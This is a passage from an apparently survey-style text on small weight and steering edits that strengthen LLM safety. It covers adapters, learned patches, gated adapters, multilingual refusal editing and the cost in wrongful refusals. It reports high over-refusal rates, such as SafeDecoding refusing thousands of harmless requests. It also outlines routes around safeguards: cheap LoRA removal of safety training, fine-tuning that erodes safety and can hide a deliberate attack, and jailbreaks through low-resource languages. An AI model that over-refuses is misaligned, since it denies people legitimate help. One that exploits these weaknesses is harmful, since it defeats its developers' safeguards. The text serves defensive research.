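Engineers call the 8 the adapter's rank. By the formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the two thin matrices contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, about 0.39% as many as W contains. Developers often adapt only two matrices per layer. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers, these adapters add about 4.2 million numbers, or 0.06% of the model's size.

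This saving limits the adapter to changing a matrix's output in at most eight independent directions, because every column of BA is a weighted sum of the eight columns of B. ROSI's edit has the same form with only one direction, but ROSI computes its numbers from averages, while LoRA learns them through training.

Since A and B are separate from W, a developer can share them as a small file, load a different pair for another customer, or delete them and get the original model back exactly. In *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024) describe adapters as plug-ins and discuss ways to combine several of them. A developer can also add BA to W once and store the result, so the model runs at its original speed.

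### A learned prefix as a safety patch

An add-on can be much smaller than this. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that a company could send to customers when it knows about a safety problem but has no new model ready. The patch consists of 50 artificial tokens that the software puts before every request. Like the soft prompts in adversarial contrastive decoding, these tokens are lists of numbers that don't correspond to any words. For Llama-2-7B, the patch has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% of the model's parameters. The file is 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the model.

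The team trains the patch to make the model imitate a safer reference model. The patch starts as the numbers that represent a written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses", and the team adjusts them until the original model tends to write what the reference model wrote. Next, they pair the two models' answers to the same prompt and keep only pairs where the reference model's answer is clearly safer and also acceptable in itself. They then use direct preference optimization to make that answer more likely than the original model's. Imitation alone barely reduced toxicity, and preference training alone made the text much less fluent.

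One of their tests used openings that tend to provoke toxic text. Each model continued every opening 25 times, and the table gives the percentage of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

| | Original | With a written safety instruction | With the patch | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.2 | 83.1 | 12.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.3 | 89.1 | 45.8 | 35.8 |
| Aya 23 8B | 96.7 | 90.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |

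On two of the three models, the patch did better than the model it imitated. In a separate run, MMLU scores fell by less than one point on the Llama models but from 49.4% to 44.0% on Aya. The toxicity scores depend heavily on wording. The reference model continued a death threat with "am going to enjoy it", which scored only 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A patch for gender bias reduced the share of Llama 2's sentences that contained gendered words from 29% to 1%. However, published examples from another model, Vicuna-7B, suggest that a patch can do this by making the text less specific to the opening it continues. The patched model wrote the same description of a sociable person who is eager to learn after an opening about a friend who likes grey and after one about a friend who likes collecting.

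The team tested the patch on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The patch reduced the attack success rate from 68–70% to zero on Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It also stopped three kinds of jailbreak that had worked every time. These results are less impressive because the team had first fine-tuned the unpatched models to be more compliant, and it doesn't report testing whether the patched models refuse harmless requests.

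The comparison with larger updates is closer. The reference model in Llama 2's toxicity test was trained on 24,576 preference pairs with a form of LoRA, so that test did not compare the patch with full fine-tuning. When Arif and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the patch's data, a rank-16 adapter reduced Llama 2's toxicity score by 73%, while the patch and a rank-1 adapter each reduced it by 69%. The patch is therefore attractive mainly because it is small and easy to distribute.

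Unlike software patches, these patches can interfere with each other when combined. With the toxicity patch alone, Llama 2 wrote something toxic for 43% of openings in a further test. The figure rose to 83% after the team froze that patch and trained a second one for gender bias to run alongside it. Training a single patch on both problems in turn gave 58%, and averaging two separate patches gave 100%. A company that released a patch for each new problem could undo its earlier fixes.

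### An adapter with a gate

A safety adapter normally acts on every request, including school mathematics problems. *CLEAR* (2026) adds a gate, a small network that sets how strongly the adapter acts on each request. An adapted matrix then computes

h′ = (W + gΔW)h

where h is the matrix's input, ΔW is the adapter's product BA, and g is the gate's output, between 0 and 1. At 0 the model is exactly the original, and at 1 the adapter acts at full strength.

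The software first runs the prompt through the model with the adapter off. The gate then computes g, a single number, from the prompt's hidden states at three middle and late layers, and g stays the same for the whole answer. The gate is tiny, with 664,129 parameters in one version by the team's count. Hegazy and colleagues' controller works similarly, but it scales a fixed steering vector, while CLEAR trains the gate and the adapter together. The adapter trains only on harmful prompts with safe answers. The gate also trains on harmless prompts, some written to look like jailbreaks, with extra weight on the harmful and harmless prompts it does not separate well.

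The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent.

| | HarmBench ASR | Over-refusal (XSTest) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.25 | 2.80 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.00 | 10.80 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
| LoRA adapter, always on | 0.00 | 6.40 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| CLEAR | 0.50 | 4.80 | 73.46 | 63.62 |

CLEAR is nearly as safe as the always-on adapter, and it scores 6.7 points higher in mathematics than that adapter and 7.1 points higher than full fine-tuning. This is likely because mathematics problems are very different from harmful requests, so the gate gives them a low score and the output depends almost entirely on the original weights. The always-on adapter has learned only to respond to harmful prompts, but it also changes the model's computation on mathematics problems.

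The MMLU results fit this explanation less well, because CLEAR lost slightly more on that benchmark than either of the other methods. A closed gate would have left the score unchanged, so the gate must have been partly open for many of these questions. Perhaps questions about law, medicine or computer security resemble risky prompts more than arithmetic does. On a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, CLEAR raised over-refusal from 4.8% to 9.6%, while the always-on adapter slightly reduced it.

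The gate also gives harmful and harmless prompts fairly similar average scores. On Qwen2.5 models, the averages differed by only 0.09 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.24 at 7 billion, although the chance that the gate scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one rose from 78% to 96%. CLEAR still cut HarmBench attack success to 2% or less on all four Qwen models, with little loss of ability. The team didn't test an always-on adapter on these models, so it is hard to tell how much the gate contributed.

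If a harmful prompt gets a low score, the user receives roughly the original model's answer. The software doesn't recompute the score as the answer develops, so the gate can't correct the error later.

### Safety adapters for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. Training a model to do this often weakens its refusals, and later safety training can damage its reasoning, which researchers call the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suspected that full fine-tuning changes far more than necessary. In a 14-billion-parameter model, it had changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, although earlier work suggested that refusal depends on only a few.

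Researchers fine-tuned three open reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests. Each training answer was a short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the originals, apart from slight drops in a few cases. A rank-1 adapter was enough. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the adapter could be limited to one matrix in each of 16 middle layers, out of 48, with little or no loss.

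Some of the safety tax may be over-refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer the programming questions, which are harmless. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model can lose points even if it can still program.

The pair also offer a theory of when LoRA should work. In a simplified linear model, they prove that the damage to an existing ability is at most about

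C × (r − s) / d

where r is the adapter's rank, s is the rank that the safety task needs, d measures how many dimensions the existing ability occupies, and C is the error of a model that has lost the ability completely. Suppose the rank is 3 higher than necessary. If the ability occupies 100 dimensions, the loss is at most about 3% of C, but if it occupies 5, the limit is 60%. Complex reasoning presumably occupies many dimensions, so it should survive a small adapter well.

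Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the theory on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that doesn't use extended reasoning. LoRA gave a poor trade-off between safety and ability, as the theory predicts, but the model was also much smaller than the others, which could explain the result equally well. In the CLEAR study, the always-on adapter lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score by eight points, which fits the theory, but *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that LoRA safety patches preserve the performance of ordinary instruction-following models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test jailbreaks, so their results are evidence only about plain harmful requests.

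### Training on 50 tokens

LoRA limits how training can change a matrix, while *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) limits which tokens the training acts on. It shares its name with a steering method by Ghosh and colleagues, but uses steering only to produce a teacher for the model.

The teacher is a copy of the model with a refusal direction added to its hidden states at every token. This copy refuses everything, even harmless requests. It is given 160 harmless instructions, and the tokens whose probability the steering raises most are recorded for the first five to seven positions of each refusal. The 50 tokens that come up most often become the safety tokens.

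The unsteered model then writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful requests. At each position in an answer, training compares the model's probabilities for the 50 safety tokens with the teacher's and moves them closer to the teacher's. The comparison excludes all other tokens, of which these models have more than 100,000. Researchers call this on-policy distillation because the model learns from the teacher's probabilities on answers the model wrote itself.

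Averaged over seven sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 4.59% to 1.48% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.87% to 0.91% on Qwen3-4B. It fell only from 3.75% to 3.54% on Llama-3-8B, where a rival method did better. The average score on five tests of ability changed by less than one point on each of the four models. When the team compared the whole vocabulary instead of the 50 tokens, the models did worse in mathematics and programming, by nearly four points on Llama-3.2-3B.

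The results are sensitive to which tokens are chosen. When Li and colleagues picked them from the ordinary model's answers instead of the steered copy's, most were line breaks. Llama-3-8B learned to insert empty paragraphs instead of refusing, and its attack success rate on one test rose from 1% to 75%. Looking only at the first position also gave poor candidates, mainly words such as "Sorry" and "I". When they looked at seven positions, they found words such as "illegal" and "unethical", which come up when a model explains a refusal. Including these words should help with the shallow alignment that Qi, Panda and colleagues described, where safety training changes little beyond the opening words of an answer.

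All four models were already fairly safe, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. The main tests also don't include an over-refusal benchmark such as XSTest, which would be useful because the teacher refuses everything.

### Ordinary fine-tuning can undo safety

Because adapters are easy to train, they also make it easier to weaken a model's safety. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), earlier researchers used LoRA to remove a model's safety training for less than $200. The same paper found that fine-tuning on harmless audio data can erode the safety of models that take speech as input, even without an attacker.

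Bhardwaj and colleagues found this erosion with harmless text, and *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Training a LoRA adapter for the chat version of Llama 2 on about 50,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset raised the attack success rate from 3.03% to 86.67%. This rate overstates the damage because it counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. GPT-4 rated the replies 2.25 on average on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.06 for the original model. For Llama 3, the attack success rate rose by only about three percentage points.

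*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for why further training erodes safety, even when the examples are harmless. Safety training is shallow and mostly affects a small share of the parameters, so a little further training can overwrite it. Pre-training also uses vastly more data than safety training, and a model seems to revert easily toward what it learned in pre-training. Some harmless examples erode safety more than others, depending on their content and on how closely they resemble the examples from safety training.

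### Safe LoRA

RESTA repairs this damage by subtracting a harm vector. Safe LoRA, a method by Hsu and colleagues, needs no harmful examples. It subtracts the weights of the model before post-training from those of the chat model. Many developers of open models publish both versions. For each layer, the subtraction gives a matrix V of the changes made by post-training. Safe LoRA then keeps the part of a new adapter that lies along those changes.

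Suppose post-training moved a layer in only one direction, (0.6, 0.8). If the adapter moves the layer by (2, 1), trimming keeps only the part along that direction, (1.2, 1.6). If the adapter moves it by (4, −3), which is at right angles to that direction, trimming removes the whole update. Trimming every layer this way would also remove much of what the adapter had learned, so Safe LoRA trims only the layers whose updates would change most. In one test, trimming about 11% of the layers was enough for Llama 2, compared with about 35% for Llama 3.

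| Llama 2 7B chat, fine-tuned on | ASR with ordinary LoRA | ASR with Safe LoRA | Quality with ordinary LoRA | Quality with Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 86.67% | 6.67% | 5.06 of 10 | 5.62 of 10 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.45% | 8.79% | 50.66% | 49.79% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.76% | 3.03% | 4.54 of 10 | 6.34 of 10 |

The quality scores come from MT-Bench, except in the second row, where the score measures how closely the model's summaries match human ones. That row is the best evidence for the method because the model clearly kept the skill it gained from fine-tuning, before which it scored only 34%.

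In the last row, Hsu and colleagues trimmed every layer, and the resulting model had the same attack success rate as the original and nearly the same MT-Bench score (6.31 originally). Trimming seems to have cancelled the adapter almost entirely, and the mathematics suggests a reason. Real post-training changes a layer in thousands of directions, and if V covers all of them, an exact projection removes nothing. But most of the experiments use a quicker formula, VVᵀ divided by the size of V, which rescales each direction according to how much post-training changed it. When those changes are small, the formula shrinks the whole update. Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by weakening the adapter in the layers it selects, not only by steering it in a safe direction.

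Later work suggests that Safe LoRA needs careful setup. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reran it on four Llama and Qwen models and had to tune the threshold for selecting layers. With Qwen-2, the choice of reference model also mattered. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that such limits on weight changes work poorly for reasoning models, because learning to reason takes longer training and larger weight changes, so they add safety afterwards. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) acts earlier than Safe LoRA, by protecting safety-relevant directions during fine-tuning.

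Other researchers try to remove the damaging examples before training starts. An ordinary toxicity filter won't find them, since nothing in them is toxic. *DataShield* (2026), which also filters training data, describes an earlier method that works out how each example would change the weights and compares this with the changes that known harmful and known safe examples would cause. Researchers can then leave out the examples that would push the model in the harmful direction. *GradShield* (2026) cites an experiment in which 100 unusual examples from harmless datasets were enough to make a model harmful. Someone who chose such examples on purpose could pass off an attack as ordinary fine-tuning.

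## Can small weight changes protect languages that safety training neglected?

Even a model that nobody has tampered with can protect people poorly when they write in a language other than English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied with 4.9% of harmful test requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

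Researchers call languages with little digital text "low-resource". *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, notes that most safety methods were first developed for English and rely on large labelled datasets, which most languages don't have. A model can therefore learn enough Tajik in pre-training to answer a dangerous question, but get almost no training in refusing one in Tajik. A developer could translate every request into English first, but this takes time, and the translation can obscure harmful intent.

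### Finding the heads that matter for a language

*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) edits about 3% of a model's weights instead. The method first looks for the attention heads that matter most in each language.

Take the prompt "awake: asleep, up: down, vanish:", which a model should continue with "appear". The team translates prompts like this into, say, Hindi, runs them through the model and records each head's average output. They then shuffle the answers ("awake: down, up: asleep, vanish:"), so that the examples no longer show what the task is and the right answer becomes less likely. Finally, they run the shuffled prompt again but replace one head's output with its recorded average. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries something the model needs. The size of the gain is called the head's indirect effect:

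indirect effect = P(r | shuffled prompt, a = ā) − P(r | shuffled prompt)

Here r is the right answer, a is the head's output, and ā is its average over the intact prompts. If restoring a head raises the probability of "appear" from 0.10 to 0.16, its indirect effect on that prompt is 0.06. The team averages this effect over five tasks (antonyms, capital cities, currencies, news topics and film reviews) and repeats the search for every head in 12 languages.

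Each head has its own block of weights in the layer's output matrix, which turns the head's 128 numbers into an addition to the hidden state. Soteria computes a harm vector, as in Safety Arithmetic, sets its entries outside the selected heads' blocks to zero, and subtracts a multiple of the result from the model's weights. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads with 524,288 output weights each. Soteria edits half the heads, or about 268 million weights. Editing only a quarter left more of the answers unsafe, and editing more than half brought smaller and smaller gains.

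Half of the heads is a lot for a method that aims to find those specific to a language. If the team had picked half the heads at random for each of two languages, the two selections would still have shared about half their heads.

### Results by language

The main test set, MultiJail, has 315 harmful questions in each of ten languages, and the team used Google Translate to add the languages it lacked. The team also wrote XThreatBench, with 250 prompts in each of the 12 languages, based on what Meta prohibits. They kept only prompts that a toxicity classifier scored at 0.75 or higher, so XThreatBench mostly tests how models respond to openly hostile wording. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the team left out any it declined to judge, which may have included some of the worst answers.

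The most detailed figures are for a universal version of Soteria, which uses the heads that rank highly in at least 75% of the languages. The table shows the average percentage ASR on MultiJail before and after the edit. The high-resource languages are English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish; the mid-resource languages are Arabic, Thai, Bulgarian and Hindi; and the low-resource languages are Tamil, Bengali and Telugu.

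| | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 → 19 | 44 → 25 | 39 → 23 |
| Qwen2 7B | 23 → 11 | 22 → 12 | 30 → 24 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 30 → 16 | 29 → 23 | 12 → 3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20 → 4 | 24 → 18 | 22 → 19 |

Some failures don't show in the averages. Llama 3.1's ASR fell from 51% to 20% in Chinese but only from 34% to 32% in Bengali, a difference of about six answers. On XThreatBench, Phi-3.5 became less safe in five of the 12 languages, and its ASR in Thai rose from 5% to 16%.

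Mistral initially gave unsafe answers to only 5% of the Telugu questions (last column), but this may not mean it was safe either. A model that writes poor Telugu can look safe simply because its answers are useless.

More puzzlingly, only Qwen2 is clearly less safe in the low-resource languages before the edit. According to the paper's discussion of the language-specific version, the unedited models' ASR in these languages often exceeded 60% and rarely dropped below 40% after the edit. But in the universal version's results, the highest ASR for an unedited model in these languages is 52%. Both accounts describe the same models and test set, so at least one of them must be wrong.

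Choosing heads separately for each language seems to add little. On XSafety, a third test set, Llama 3.1's average ASR fell from 11.8% to 5.5% with separate selections and to 6.9% with the universal one. For the other three models, the two versions differed by about one percentage point or less. The universal version is convenient for developers because it needs only one edited model and no software to detect the user's language.

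Banerjee and colleagues also compared Soteria with three other ways of using a harm vector. On Llama 3.1 in high-resource languages, the ASR on MultiJail was 15–20% with Soteria, 25–30% with Safety Arithmetic and 30–35% with RESTA. RESTA is a weak baseline here because it was designed to repair fine-tuned models. The third alternative kept the largest 3% of the harm vector's entries, regardless of their location, and also had an ASR of 30–35%. This comparison is the most informative because the two methods change about the same number of weights. It suggests that a weight's location can matter more than how far harmful training moved it.

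### Do these heads carry harm?

The search for heads never uses a harmful request, so it may pick heads that help a model recall capital cities in Bengali but don't affect whether the model will explain how to make a weapon in Bengali.

Banerjee's doctoral thesis compares editing the heads Soteria selects with editing random ones. On MultiJail, editing random heads lowered Llama 3.1's ASR from 42% to 32% in high-resource languages and from 39% to 34% in low-resource ones. Editing Soteria's heads lowered it to 19% and 23%, respectively. The results were much closer in mid-resource languages, at 29% for random heads and 24% for Soteria's. On XThreatBench, neither edit changed Qwen2's ASR of 16% in low-resource languages.

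If the team drew half of all the heads at random, about half of those would also be in Soteria's selection, so we might expect random heads to give half of Soteria's benefit even if the other half contributed nothing. Across both models and all three groups, random heads achieved about 40% of Soteria's reduction on MultiJail, which is decent evidence that the selection matters.

It's weaker evidence that the selected heads are the ones responsible for harmful answers. Fine-tuning on harmful answers may change more active heads by a larger amount, in which case selecting those heads simply produces a larger edit. A control that changed random heads by the same total amount would help distinguish these explanations.

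### Copying English safety neurons

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, choose what to edit by finding "safety neurons", which are neurons in the feed-forward networks whose activity differs strongly and consistently between harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the English safety neurons also made answers safer in other languages, but by varying amounts. The safety neurons of low-resource languages overlapped less with the English ones, which may explain the variation.

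Their method therefore changes the weights that feed the safety neurons, so that a harmful request in Bengali activates them in roughly the same pattern as the same request in English. It looks for the change ΔW that minimizes

‖XₕΔW − D‖² + γ‖XₛΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

Xₕ contains the neurons' inputs for harmful requests in the low-resource language, and D is the gap between the neurons' current activity on those requests and the English pattern. Xₛ contains the inputs for harmless requests. The first term closes the gap, the second limits changes in the neurons' activity on harmless requests, and the third keeps the edit small. γ and λ weight the last two terms.

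Suppose a safety neuron's activity is 1 for a harmful request in Bengali and 3 for the same request in English. If the neuron's inputs are (1, 1) for the Bengali request and (1, 0) for a harmless one, adding (0, 2) to its weights raises its activity for the Bengali request to 3 and doesn't change its activity for the harmless one. For many requests at once, a direct formula gives the weight change that is the best compromise, without any training, but someone still has to translate example requests into each language.

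The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests Qwen2.5-7B answered unsafely. MPO is a training method meant to make a model prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as in English.

| | English | Chinese | Japanese | Hebrew | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16 | 12 | 39 | 48 | 98 |
| Weight edit | 3 | 5 | 9 | 24 | 60 |
| MPO training | 6 | 5 | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 11 |

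Bengali most needed improvement but improved least in proportion with the edit. Training worked far better for Bengali, and adding the edit to it more than halved the remaining unsafe answers. On two small Llama models, the edit alone slightly increased unsafe answers in Hebrew, for example from 109 to 115 on the 1-billion-parameter model. Scores on multilingual tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by at most 2.5 percentage points on any of the seven models.

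### Reusing the English refusal direction

A defender with no examples in the target language can try a steering vector from English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* studied 14 languages and found that a direction taken from English prompts could switch off refusals in other languages almost perfectly. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) instead used a direction found with only English prompts to steer models toward refusal in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. This restored refusals on four model architectures with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and MMLU scores fell by less than 0.35 percentage points.

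The approach assumes that the model represents harmfulness in the other language but fails to act on it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found evidence for this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across 23 languages, a harmfulness direction derived from high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages nearly as well as in high-resource ones. But CAST, which steers the model only when a request looks harmful, worked poorly across languages.

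Other results are less encouraging. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured how much of the English refusal direction reappears when the model reads harmful prompts in another language, and found only a weak connection for low-resource languages. In the study of Qwen2.5-14B, adding the English direction worked for Belarusian but had limited effect in the languages where the model was least safe. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that a training method consistently did worse when it used data from high-resource languages only than when it also used data from the other languages.

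A model's proficiency in the language could explain much of this disagreement. If the model was trained on a lot of Bengali text, a harmful request in Bengali may produce hidden states close to those for the English version, which gives an English steering vector a similar signal to amplify. A request in Bashkir may produce too little of that signal. This is a guess, since none of these studies varied a model's proficiency in a language while holding everything else fixed.

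### What each intervention costs

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied the problem in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 19 layers. In the middle layers, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was almost the same in English as in five Indian languages. But the change in hidden states that accompanies a refusal occurs mostly in the last layers and is nearly at right angles to that direction. The experts most associated with harm were also largely the same across languages in the middle layers but almost entirely different by the end. The model seems to detect harm in Bengali requests but fail to refuse them.

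Adding the harm direction at one layer during a single pass had no useful effect on the output, because the change faded within about two layers. Adding it again for every new token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones.

The pair then tried changing the last layer directly. Its experts promote refusal and its attention heads counteract it, so the pair strengthened the experts and weakened the attention heads. To check for damage to the model, they measured how much its perplexity on ordinary text rose.

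| Change to Sarvam-30B | Answered harmful requests that it now refused | Perplexity compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the last layer's attention output | 54% | 1.09 times |
| Cut that output to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 times |
| Double the last layer's expert output | 50% | 2.16 times |
| Triple the output of the expert that every token uses | 0% | 23.7 times |
| Edit the 8 heads most responsible | 3% | 1.01 times |
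| Switch off the 4 heads most responsible | 0% | 0.94 times |

Halving the attention output clearly worked best of these, and it made the model refuse only 1 of 35 harmless requests. The 50% result for doubling the expert output comes from only six requests, and the answers were garbled. Editing individual heads took little compute but had no effect, since 3% of the answers counted as refusals without any edit.

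That last result seems to contradict Soteria, which gets its improvement from editing heads. However, Kompella and Mahajan changed at most eight heads in one layer, while Soteria changes 512 throughout the model. Even Soteria did noticeably worse with a quarter of the heads than with half. Weakening all the heads in Sarvam's last layer together did work, so both studies could be right if many heads each contribute a little. The test of the head edits was also weaker than the tests of the other changes, because most of the model's answers hit the length limit before it had either refused or complied.

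The models differ too. Soteria's four are ordinary models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, while Sarvam is a much larger mixture-of-experts model that reasons before it answers. Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of their analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that doesn't reason first. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. They found the same opposition between experts and attention, but the most effective change they reported for this model, strengthening a whole band of experts, raised refusals by only 24 percentage points, to 59%, before it stopped helping. An intervention that works on one model may therefore need different settings or a different target on another.

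A direct test would be to switch off Soteria's eight strongest heads in Llama 3.1, or to apply Soteria to Sarvam. If switching off eight heads were enough in Llama, the difference would probably come from the models. If doing so had no effect, the number of heads would be the more likely explanation.

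## What does added safety cost in wrongful refusals and lost ability?

Nearly all of these methods have a setting for how strongly they change the model. At low settings, unsafe answers become rarer and little else changes. As a developer turns the setting up, the model starts to refuse harmless requests, and eventually its answers become less accurate and less fluent. Plotting safety against usefulness at each setting gives a curve. Changing the setting only moves the model along this curve, so to avoid the trade-off, a method has to produce a better curve, where the model is more useful at the same level of safety.

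### The shape of the curve

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived a formula for each side of the trade-off. If a model gives a safe answer with probability p, then steering it with strength r raises the odds of a safe answer to at least

e^(2cr) × p / (1 − p)

where c depends on how well the steering vector separates safe answers from unsafe ones. On unrelated questions, in the simplest version of their second formula, the probability of a correct answer falls to at most

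a / (a + (1 − a)(1 + k²r²/2))

where a is the accuracy without steering and k measures how much noise the vector adds. For small pushes, safety rises in proportion to r, while accuracy falls in proportion to r². The table shows an example with c = 1 and k = 0.5, which are within the ranges that fitted the team's measurements.

| Steering strength | Safe answers (at least) | Correct answers (at most) |
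|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 59% |
| 1 | 71% | 57% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 99% | 41% |

The first unit of steering strength raises safety by 46 percentage points and lowers accuracy by 3. The third raises safety by about 4 points and lowers accuracy by about 9. Wolf and colleagues found curves of roughly these shapes when they steered a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, for both MMLU questions and programming.

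The second formula assumes that a safety vector affects unrelated answers at random. That is plausible for a question about international law, but not for "How do I kill a Python process?", where the vector pushes the model directly toward a refusal. Wrongful refusals can therefore rise much faster than the formula for accuracy suggests.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured this on Gemma-2-9B. They chose 200 prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. They then steered the model along directions they found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, few of which are active at once. The table shows the percentage of prompts the model refused with two of these directions.

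| Steering strength | Inappropriate-topics direction: harmful | Same direction: harmless | General safety direction: harmful | Same direction: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 62 | 47 | 66 | 49 |
| 30 | 77 | 49 | 89 | 70 |
| 60 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 |

With the first direction, the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts grows to 28 points and then shrinks to 5. The best setting is somewhere in the middle and differs between directions. These prompts are harder than normal traffic, because the model had already got half of them wrong.

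The best setting also differs between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusal vectors made Llama models refuse many more prompts they would otherwise have accepted, but had a moderate effect on Qwen and a smaller one on Gemma. Banerjee and colleagues found the least over-refusal when they multiplied SafeInfer's steering vector by 0.5, and more when the multiplier was either smaller or larger.

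### Why one strength for every request makes it worse

Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 3 on its refusal direction. A blunt request for a bomb recipe scores 5, the Python question 2, a well-disguised jailbreak 1, and a request for a cake recipe −4. Adding 2.5 to every score makes the model refuse the jailbreak, now at 3.5, but also the Python question, now at 4.5. Any fixed increase large enough to block the jailbreak also blocks the Python question, which always scores higher. The cake request still gets an answer, but its hidden state shifts too, which can make the recipe worse.

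A permanent change to the weights can cause the same problem. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model only on refusals made it refuse nearly all harmful requests, but also made it much worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

### What happens with 100,000 requests

Percentages alone don't show how many people a method affects. Suppose a chatbot built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, 5,000 are harmless but sound harmful, and 94,000 are ordinary. The table estimates the effects of SafeInfer and SafeDecoding, which corrects only the first two tokens, by applying Banerjee and colleagues' AdvBench rates to the harmful requests and their XSTest rates to those that only sound harmful. This assumes that the rates hold for real users and that neither method affects the ordinary requests.

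| | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers prevented | Extra refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama 2 | 200 | 892 | | |
| SafeInfer | 27 | 1,005 | 173 | 113 |
| SafeDecoding | 49 | 4,015 | 151 | about 3,120 |

SafeInfer wrongly refuses about two more people for every three unsafe answers it prevents. SafeDecoding wrongly refuses about 21 more for each one.

Whether the added safety is worth the extra refusals can depend on the mix of requests. A help site for programmers might receive only 100 harmful requests but 5,000 harmless ones that sound harmful. SafeInfer would then prevent 17 unsafe answers and add the same 113 refusals, while SafeDecoding would prevent 15 and add about 3,120. If a service instead received 1,000 harmful requests and only 100 harmless ones that sounded harmful, SafeInfer would add 2 refusals and SafeDecoding would add 62, and either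 method would look worthwhile.

A developer also has to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is. If one unsafe answer is as bad as ten wrongful refusals, SafeInfer is worth using when there are fewer than about 77 harmless but alarming requests for every harmful one, and SafeDecoding when there are fewer than about 2.4.

These figures are only as good as the rates behind them, and there are several reasons to doubt those:

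- Xu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of zero for the unmodified Llama 2 on AdvBench, which would leave no unsafe answers to prevent. Against one automated jailbreak, however, their figure fell from 32% to zero with SafeDecoding. If all 1,000 harmful requests used that jailbreak, the method would prevent 320 unsafe answers.
- SafeInfer's 113 extra refusals come from a difference of five or six questions on XSTest, so the true number could easily be zero or twice as large.
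- Banerjee and colleagues also used OKTest, another set of harmless questions with alarming words. The unmodified model scored 0.14, and both SafeInfer and SafeDecoding scored 0.10. If these are refusal rates, as is usual for this test, both methods would cause 200 fewer refusals among the 5,000 requests, and SafeDecoding's apparent disadvantage would disappear.
- A rise of just one percentage point in refusals of ordinary requests would add 940, more than eight times SafeInfer's total in the table.

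The OKTest result is the most troubling of these because it comes from the same team and model as the 80.30% on XSTest. SafeDecoding could cause a huge number of wrongful refusals or none, depending on which test's alarming-sounding questions are more like the ones people ask.

### Would a plain prompt do better?

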